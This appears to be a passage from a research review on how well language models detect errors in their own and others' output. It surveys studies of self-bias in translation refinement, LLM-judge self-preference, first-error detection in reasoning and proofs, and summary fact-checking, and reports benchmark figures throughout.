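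These shares would lead to opposite conclusions about DeepSeek-V3's self-diagnoses. If 17% of its 1,747 unmatched reports were valid, along with all 174 matched ones, its true precision would be about 0.25. If 82% of the unmatched reports were valid, as in Kim and colleagues' data, it would be 0.83. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because the AI reviewers could raise at most five criticisms per paper and had a reason to choose their best ones, while DeepSeek-V3 had no such limit. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 0.09 that comes from counting every unmatched report as a false alarm.

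## Does it matter that the model wrote the text itself?

The low overlap in Tan and colleagues' study could come from a general weakness at finding errors or from a weakness specific to the model's own text. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult maths solutions step by step, shows how easily a general weakness could be mistaken for a specific one. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to find.

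To separate a model's bias toward its own text from a tendency to overrate all text, the model that wrote the text and several other models have to check it. Comparing the model's score for its own text with a human's score isn't enough, because the model might overrate all text equally.

### Ten rounds of self-refinement

The best-known study of self-bias in translation relies mostly on that weaker comparison. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality:

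$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's expected score for its $i$-th output, and $\theta_i$ is the true score, ideally from a human annotator. A positive bias means the model overrates its own output.

Six models, including GPT-4, translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model listed the errors in its translation, revised it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The self-score subtracted 1 point for each minor error on the list and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. A model therefore over-rated its translation if it listed too few errors or rated them too mildly. The loop kept a revision only if its self-score was higher than the previous one.

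Human annotation of every translation would have been too expensive, so the study mostly used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. As a check, one graduate student marked the errors in 50 Yoruba–English examples from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds, by comparing each translation with a reference.

| Model | Human score, before and after | Self-score, before and after | Self-bias, before and after |
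|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 | 8.06, 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 | 19.6, 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 | 9.62, 17.6 |

(Gemini's scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not the published 9.62.)

By the end, GPT-4 listed the equivalent of one minor error in every two translations, while the student still marked the equivalent of three major errors per translation, the same as before the loop began.

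For example, the reference translation for one of the Yoruba sentences is about "4-month-old mice" that "used to be diabetic" and no longer are.

| Version | GPT-4's translation (main clause) | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
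| Second revision | "we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

The draft names the wrong animal, gives the animals' age as their number and reverses what happened to them. GPT-4 gave it the same low score as the human did. It then revised the draft twice, but left all three mistakes in place and mostly swapped one phrase for another, such as "without diabetes" for "non-diabetic". Yet GPT-4 listed no errors in the last version and so rated it as perfect, though it was as bad as the draft.

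### How much of the rise is selection?

Part of the growth in self-bias probably comes from the rule for keeping revisions, because a revision that GPT-4 over-rated by accident was more likely to be kept than one it under-rated. Suppose that the draft and all ten revisions were equally good, and that GPT-4's scores were unbiased but had random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the 11 scores would then be about 6 points too high on average, which is close to the actual rise of 6.5 points in GPT-4's bias.

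Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. Three open models each generated several translations of a sentence and picked the one they had given the best score, without revising any of them. Mixtral's bias was 12.4 with a single translation and 18.5 when it picked the best of 32. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9.

Selection can't explain the 8-point bias in GPT-4's first drafts, because nothing had been selected yet. But the bias may not be specific to GPT-4's own work. Models have relatively little training data in Yoruba, so GPT-4 might have over-rated any model's Yoruba translations.

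A smaller experiment gives some evidence against that. Xu and colleagues had a separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, translate 100 Yoruba sentences. GPT-4 and Gemini scored these translations lower than BLEURT did, so they didn't overrate all translations. After each model had paraphrased the translations in its own style, its scores rose relative to BLEURT's, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as better. This suggests a preference for the model's own wording, but paraphrasing changed the text as well as its author, and BLEURT may give low scores to good paraphrases that differ from the reference.

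### The same error in two places

A different kind of experiment keeps the error identical and changes only where it appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, which was revised in 2026, gave models questions with a wrong answer already filled in. One question asks for 1 + 1, and the answer given is 3. In one condition, this answer appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and the model could continue from there. In the other, it appeared in the user's message, and the model replied. Tsui calls the gap between them the self-correction blind spot:

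$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. If the model never recovers from the error in either its own turn or the user's, the blind spot is 0 by definition.

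The tests used trivial questions, school word problems with a planted reasoning error, and harder maths problems with real errors from other models' solutions. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On the word problems, these models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's turn, but only 18% when it was in their own.

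Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% of those in its own, even though it could clearly produce the right answers. On the word problems, it corrected 97.4% of the errors in the user's turn and 65.5% of those in its own.

This is strong evidence that models often fail to correct errors that they could correct. It's weaker evidence about authorship, because the models hadn't written the errors in either condition, and Tsui limits the claim to the effect of the conversational role. The model also had no instruction to look for errors in its own turn. After "The answer is 3" it could stop, and in the published example it did. Consistent with this, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

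In many evaluate-then-refine loops, the draft arrives in the user's turn with an explicit request to find errors. Xu and colleagues told the model that it was an annotator of machine translation quality, then showed it a source and a translation without mentioning who had translated it. Tan and colleagues also gave the model the draft as text to examine in their self-diagnosis prompt. Most of the 64.5% therefore probably doesn't apply to loops like these. It may apply better to a chatbot that has to notice its own mistake while writing.

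Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had little or no blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Reasoning is now common in the strongest models, so the average for the 14 older models isn't a good estimate for current ones.

Tsui also tested real errors made by the models, all of which the models had, by definition, left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the data. These figures come from three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They are a lower bound on the errors the models could have corrected in their own turn, and some of the successes may just be lucky second attempts. Even so, moving the errors to the user's turn left about nine in ten uncorrected, which suggests that the main problem for small models is a lack of ability.

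In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested something closer to a real loop. A model, identified in the logs as Claude Opus 4.6, generated 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. It then reviewed them either in the same session or in a new one. F1 was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The new session also omitted the original request, so two things changed at once, and the records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output. Still, the results don't suggest that a model is much less accurate when it reviews a text in the conversation that produced it.

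### Several judges, one text

Newer studies have made the comparison Xu and colleagues lacked. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight current models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. The main measure is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did on average. Because all eight models judged the same answers, writing good answers does not by itself make a model look biased.

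The first two columns of ranks below follow from the published average ranks and win rates. The last column compares the score the author gave with the average score from the other judges, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
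| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias barely changed when the judges had no scoring criteria, and it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, when they could see the model names. So knowing who wrote an answer doesn't seem to be the main cause. A model may rank answers by the same standards it used to write its own.

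The study measures disagreement between models, so it can't tell us whether they rated their own answers higher than was medically justified. The doctors' review was incomplete, so GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle be right about its answers and the other seven judges wrong, though this seems unlikely to explain all eight results.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge work that contained none of their own wording. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's choices and their own on a 7-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices a higher average score. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average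 preference was 0.003 points. The clear preference found with medical answers was absent here, so it may depend on a model's own wording, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

A model's scores can also depend on whether it is told that a text is its own. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on average than when the label attributed them to another language model, whether or not the label was true. A developer who writes "here is your translation" in a self-diagnosis prompt might get a more lenient error list than one who writes "here is a translation", although nobody seems to have tested this.

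### Favouritism or a shared blind spot?

A model may rate its own wrong answer too highly because it favours its own work or because the question is too hard for it. To separate these causes, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judging model's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the model still preferred its own. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, so only about a tenth was specific to the judging model's own work.

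In the German–English translation data, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse translations a 42.4% chance of winning, but only 3.1 percentage points of that were specific to its own work. The figures were 31.0% and 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 23.3% and 8.1 points for Gemma-2-9B. All three differences were statistically significant. These are small, old models, and other language models decided which translation was better, but the results suggest that authorship has a real but modest effect on judgments of translations.

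On medical images, the effect is much larger. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about scans and other images, then judge a fixed set of wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models'. Its odds of accepting them were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after controlling for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers, for example, would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

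The models probably miss their own errors because they repeat the same mistakes when checking, not because they favour their own text. When they answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. A model that misreads a scan usually misreads it again when checking, and a model that takes a Yoruba word to mean "rats" will probably find nothing wrong with "rats" in its draft.

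This also helps explain why the two studies found effects of such different sizes. Roytburg and colleagues showed the judge a better answer next to its own, which could reveal the mistake. Jin and colleagues showed their models only one answer, which is closer to a refinement loop, where a model usually gets only its own draft. Jin and colleagues' larger effect may therefore be more relevant, although it comes from a different task and small models.

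How convincing an error is matters even when the model didn't write it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model checked wrong answers from elsewhere and replaced 75% of the plausible ones, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. A model's own errors are usually plausible to it, since it would otherwise have written something else.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was known. Using only the criteria that an output had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

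| Judge | Following instructions (e.g. "no commas") | Passing code tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (not significant) | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (not significant) | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 (not significant) |

GPT-5 could reach a ratio of 20 on the code tests without extreme favouritism. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and it rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a moderate error rate on its own code gives a high ratio. Its own faulty code also contains the bugs it failed to avoid when writing, which it may miss again when checking. The low ratios for simple instructions fit this explanation, because a comma is easy to spot regardless of which model wrote it.

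### Too many errors, too high a score

Tan and colleagues' results seem to contradict the findings on self-bias. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in its own translations where the judge marked 643, so its list looks too harsh. GPT-4's lists in Xu and colleagues' study were far too mild. The self-scores in Xu and colleagues' study came from the error lists, so the difference can't be explained by models listing errors strictly but scoring them generously.

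Some of the conflict arises because the lists were compared with different standards. Tan and colleagues' judge was apparently much more lenient than the professional translators, so a list can include errors the judge wouldn't mark and still miss errors, or underrate their severity, by a professional's standard. The languages also differed. DeepSeek-V3 was translating between languages with plenty of training data, so it had a better chance of detecting problems than GPT-4 had with Yoruba.

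A model can also report too many errors and still rate its text too highly, even compared with a single expert. In an invented example using Xu and colleagues' weights, an expert marks two major errors and one minor one. The model lists six minor errors, including the expert's minor one, but misses both major ones. It then fixes all six.

| Version | Expert's list | Model's list | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
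| Draft | 2 major, 1 minor (−11) | 6 minor (−6) | 5 |
| Revision | 2 major (−10) | None (0) | 10 |

The model finds twice as many errors in the draft as the expert does, but the score it gives the draft is 5 points too high because it misses the two major errors. After the revision, the model finds no errors, while the expert still finds both major ones. The revision improved the translation by 1 point but raised the model's own score by 6.

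Separate studies have measured several parts of this. Tan and colleagues found both the surplus of reports and the missed errors, although they measured both only against a language model. Xu and colleagues found that models' scores for their own output rose while human scores didn't. Jin and colleagues found something similar over five rounds of checking and revising. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong but accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

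The claim that all of this happens together in one loop is an inference, since no study appears to have tracked false reports, missed errors and self-scores in the same drafts against expert annotations. The results for the Pali translations suggest that the surplus consists mostly of minor errors, but this is unproven. A self-score could rise either because the model approves of its own corrections or because the loop discards low-scoring revisions. Scoring every revision, including the discarded ones, would show which explanation is right.

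GPT-5.6 Terra, a current model, shows a similar combination. It scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. The simplest explanation is that Terra scores all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the others. A long list of errors in a model's own draft is therefore poor evidence that the model is unbiased.

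## Does the same gap appear in reasoning, code and summaries?

Professional translators often mark different errors in the same sentence, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has missed a clear error or a debatable one. Mistakes in arithmetic and logic are much less open to dispute. If debatable errors were the main reason for the gap between models and experts, the gap should nearly vanish on such tasks. It didn't for older models, and although newer ones do much better on simple exercises, they still miss many errors in difficult proofs.

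### Finding the first wrong step

To test whether a model can find mistakes in reasoning, researchers usually give it a solution in numbered steps and ask it to identify the first wrong step or answer "no mistake". They ignore later steps because a step can follow correctly from a wrong one. If a solution uses 2 for x when x is 3, then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but the result is wrong.

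*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this kind called BIG-Bench Mistake. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote 2,186 solutions to five kinds of puzzle. For four of the kinds, at least three people without specialist training marked the first mistake in each solution. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order. In one puzzle, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It compared the letters correctly for three steps, then dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth. A model that checks this solution gets credit only for answering "step 4".

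The human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha between 0.979 and 0.998. GPT-4, the best of the five models, gave the right answer for 53% of the solutions when it judged each step separately and for 40% when it judged the whole solution at once. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have detected no mistakes in two of the puzzles, word sorting and logical deduction. Its scores on whole solutions, 11.33% and 2.00% respectively, are exactly what a program would get by answering "no mistake" every time.

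When the models judged each step separately, they also reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra question is another chance for a false alarm. Models that check their own translations segment by segment probably run the same risk. But this can't explain why Tan and colleagues' models listed more errors than the judge, since the judge also worked one sentence at a time.

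von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with newer models. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with a simple average across the five puzzles.

| Model | Word sorting | Shuffled objects | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Brackets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 39.8 |
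| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 2.8 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 15.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 50.8 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 38.1 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.7 | 92.0 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so reasoning before answering seems to account for much of the improvement. OpenAI's o3 dates from 2025, and the strongest current models would probably score higher. PaLM 2 wrote every solution, and none of the models in the table was checking its own work, so von Recum and colleagues go too far when they take the results as a sign that models can identify their own errors.

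*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the same task on harder material. Twelve open models wrote 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and people with doctoral-level training marked the first error. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. (The paper also calls this F1, but it doesn't use precision.) GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

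Even here, the experts often disagreed at first. Each solution went to three experts, then to a fourth and a fifth if necessary, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept for the hardest problems, the first three experts had agreed on 48%. If they discarded the same share of faulty solutions to these problems as of solutions overall, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of them, even though they had a correct solution to consult. ProcessBench therefore contains only errors that experts could agree on, so a model's score on it may overstate how well the model finds errors in general.

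ProcessBench is now too easy as a test of whether models can tell if a solution contains an error. *OPV* (2025) reports that most reasoning models scored above 90 on this task, though most open reasoning models still had trouble locating the error.

### Difficult proofs and models from 2026

In *Hard2Verify*, which uses the same kind of score, experts judged every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whether a solution contained any mistake, but 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. Weak checkers failed because they accepted nearly every step. Their main problem was therefore missed errors, not the many extra reports that Tan and colleagues found in translation.

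In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. Each model had to say whether the proof was valid and explain why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its comparisons agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

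| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reason did not match the experts' about a quarter of the time. Checking only whether it accepted or rejected each proof would not reveal this.

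The four models also fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts most invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejects many valid ones, and in 94 of the 95 cases that Kong and colleagues analysed, it was too strict, objecting for example to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. This resembles the surplus of minor errors in translation. The models would probably score higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had conflicted.

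A model that rarely makes a type of error can still miss it when checking proofs. Structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but they were the flaw in 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted.

### Checking its own answers

Most of these scores come from models checking other models' work, or from a mix of that and models checking their own. But in BIG-Bench Mistake, PaLM 2 checked its own solutions and got at most 25% right. GPT-3.5-Turbo got at most 15% right on the same solutions, so having written them didn't obviously put PaLM 2 at a disadvantage. Tyen and colleagues warn against reading much into PaLM 2's score, because they selected the solutions partly by whether PaLM 2's final answer was correct.

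In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 generally judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the two shares would be equal for a model that accepted every step it wrote, since it would be right about each correct step and wrong about each faulty one. The result therefore shows only that the models' self-checking was better than accepting every step.

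An older study, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), allows a cleaner test. It introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark built from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The tasks were writing a maths problem that met certain requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question could be answered. One of 14 faculty members and graduate students annotated each response, and another verified the annotation. Models only had to say whether a response contained an error, not where the error was or what type it was. Human experts scored an average F1 of 95.7 on a sample.

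Both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus checked both sets of responses. The table shows the share of faulty responses that each one flagged.

| Task | Checker | GPT-4's faulty responses | Llama 2's faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | GPT-4 | 48% | 81% |
| Maths problems | Claude 3 Opus | 36% | 73% |
| Claims and evidence | GPT-4 | 7% | 26% |
| Claims and evidence | Claude 3 Opus | 39% | 33% |
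| Answerable questions | GPT-4 | 12% | 45% |
| Answerable questions | Claude 3 Opus | 26% | 13% |

On the maths problems, both checkers found GPT-4's errors harder to detect than Llama 2's, so GPT-4 had no special difficulty with its own. On the other two tasks, GPT-4 flagged far fewer of its own faulty responses than of Llama 2's, while Claude flagged more of GPT-4's than of Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro followed Claude's pattern, so GPT-4's errors on these tasks weren't harder to see in general. A later version of GPT-4 had the same weakness as the version that wrote the responses. These results fit the finding by Jin and colleagues that models tend to repeat their mistakes when they check them, and suggest that closely related models share some of those mistakes.

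When GPT-4 flagged one of its own responses, it was usually right, with a precision between 80% and 100% depending on the task. It thus flagged far too few errors here, unlike DeepSeek-V3 in translation. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. Kamoi and colleagues found that models caught more errors, on average, when told to detect errors than when asked whether the response was valid, although the strongest models hardly changed. Tan and colleagues told their models to identify all errors, which assumes that there are some.

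### Summaries

To find factual errors in a summary, an annotator has to compare each statement with the source text. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short, appealing hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. Two crowd workers annotated each of 496 texts, marking words that contradicted the longer description, took it out of context or had no support in it. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 annotated the same texts. Each cell with two figures gives the model's F1 against the first and second sets of human marks.

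| Hotel description | What must agree | Two people | GPT-4o and people | Gemma 3 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Overlapping words | 0.34 | 0.19, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Longer | Words and error type | 0.20 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Shorter | Overlapping words | 0.28 | 0.27, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Shorter | Words and error type | 0.11 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.10 |

GPT-4o roughly matched the human level on the shorter descriptions, so Schmidtová and colleagues' conclusion that no model reached it holds only for the longer ones.

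However, these scores are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would agree with experts, because the human annotators were unreliable. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, and in-house experts who examined 60 of the human marks found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a fact in the hotel's description marked it as unsupported. Two careless people may well miss the same fact, which could be why annotators agreed with each other more on the longer descriptions, where this problem was worse.

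GPT-4o marked about 75% more errors than either group of people, often for nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few errors, but those were accurate. The models marked more errors when asked to be more lenient and given an example of a correct text.

Comparing highlighted words may also be the wrong test for summaries, since two people can describe the same factual error but highlight different words. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model describe each inconsistency in a sentence. GPT-4o then pairs these descriptions with those on a reference list. Measured against pairs made by people, GPT-4o's pairs had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. Comparing explanations in a similar way could show how many unmatched translation errors are the same errors with different spans or labels.

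### Formal mathematics and code

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone first has to translate the theorem from English into Lean, and a wrong translation can still run without errors. In one example, the English statement is about the product of two functions, but the Lean version is about their sum.

In *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors like this into correct Lean statements, then labelled each error with its category (one of 28), its location and a correction. Other models had to reproduce those labels on 7,030 statements, about a quarter of which were correct.

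| Model | Whether there is an error (F1) | Location | Correction | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 74% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.85 | 65% | 69% | 38% |

Both models were much better at locating errors than at categorizing them. If the same is true in translation, Tan and colleagues' matching rules probably rejected many correctly located errors.

Lean experts also checked 240 of Claude Sonnet 4's diagnoses and judged 86% of them correct. Two experts judged 38 of these and agreed on 36. Claude Sonnet 4 could compare each faulty statement with the correct one, which a model reviewing its own draft can't do, so this result is not directly comparable with the much worse ones for translation. The experts also judged finished diagnoses instead of writing their own, so the 86% measures how many diagnoses they found acceptable. Independent annotations might have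 matched the model's less often.

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a collection of real mistranslations that human experts had identified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 49% of these, compared with 85% of the inserted errors. All seven large general-purpose models in the study detected a smaller share of the natural errors, although GPT-5.2 dropped only from 90% to 87%. The two collections differ in other ways, so insertion may not explain all of the drop.

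*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plausibly suggests that such a drop may occur because models insert the kinds of errors that other models easily detect. But inserted errors can also be hard to find in a long text. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best model identified 39.1% of the errors inserted into scientific papers, even with ten guesses per paper.

A Lean statement is code, so *FormalRx* tests bug diagnosis, but only for errors within a single short statement. Song planted some errors in ordinary code, but the published F1 also covers errors in tutorials and presentation scripts.

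A related problem is to find, in the record of a failed AI agent, the step that made the task fail. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often using software tools. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the right step on its first guess in 45% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in about half. The best method based only on the structure of the record was right in 21%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so the text they needed may sometimes have been missing. These results leave the question about code largely open, because none of them shows how often a model's explanation of an ordinary software bug matches the actual fault.

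### What goes with higher agreement

The safest evidence comes from comparisons within one study, where the annotators and the scoring stay the same. In ProcessBench, agreement falls as the problems get harder, for people as well as for models:

| Problems | Average steps in a faulty solution | First three experts agreed on the error | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exercises (GSM8K) | 5.3 | 67% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
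| Competition problems (MATH) | 6.8 | 59% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 8.9 | 53% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | 8.6 | 48% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

Harder problems also have longer solutions, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to length. A short text alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to agree. They still disagreed about the very brief hotel texts, probably because the facts to check were in a much longer description.

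BIG-Bench Mistake shows that people agree more when anyone can check the steps. Checkable steps didn't help GPT-4 much, and the large improvement since then came from better models on the same puzzles. It is harder to say whether having a single correct answer helps. The specialised checker Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, where most problems have one, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where most don't. But much stronger models wrote the *Hard2Verify* solutions, and their mistakes are probably subtler.

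The scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because a program that reads nothing would do well on some tests and badly on others. On ReaLMistake, about 62% of GPT-4's responses contained an error, so a program that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.77. None of the 12 models reached that on any of the three tasks. On ProcessBench, a program that always answered "no mistake" would score zero on the combined measure. On the faulty solutions alone, a program that guessed from the position of the steps would be right 19% to 23% of the time, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of agents with human labels for each step, counts correct "no mistake" answers and correctly identified errors as successes in the same average, so a program that always answered "no mistake"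 would score the share of records that were free of errors.

Translation differs even more. A model that looks for the first wrong step has one target and perhaps ten possible answers. Under the strictest rule that Tan and colleagues used, a model checking a translation has to find an unknown number of errors and get the words, category and severity of each one right. o3's 84% on puzzles and DeepSeek-V3's F1 of 0.06 on translations are therefore not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would ask models and professional translators to identify the first sentence containing a major error in a draft translation.

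## Does a refiner need an accurate error list?

DeepSeek-V3's self-diagnoses had little in common with the judge's error lists, yet both the judge and professional translators scored its revised translations higher than its drafts. Revising after self-critique can therefore improve a translation even when the model and the judge list different errors. But the list may not have caused the improvement, because the translators saw a larger one when the model revised its draft without listing any errors. An accurate list seems to matter little for general polish, but much more for repairing a particular error.

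### Revising with and without a list

Tan and colleagues turned each of the judge's error lists into a score from 0 to 100:

$$s = \max\left(0,\ 100 - 1000 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}{|D|}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of errors, $w_i$ is the penalty for error $i$ (1 point if minor, 3 if major, 5 if critical), and $|D|$ is the length of the document in tokens. A 2,000-token translation with ten minor errors, four major ones and one critical one has 27 penalty points, or 13.5 per 1,000 tokens, so it scores 86.5. The scores for accuracy, fluency, and style and terminology use the same penalties, sorted by category.

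The human translators' scores are better evidence than the judge's of whether the list helped, because the judge seems to have been much more lenient. The table shows how much each revision changed the translators' scores from the first draft.

| Model | Overall: general refinement | Overall: with error list | Accuracy: general refinement | Accuracy: with error list | Style and terminology: general refinement | Style and terminology: with error list |
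|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +8.4 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +3.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
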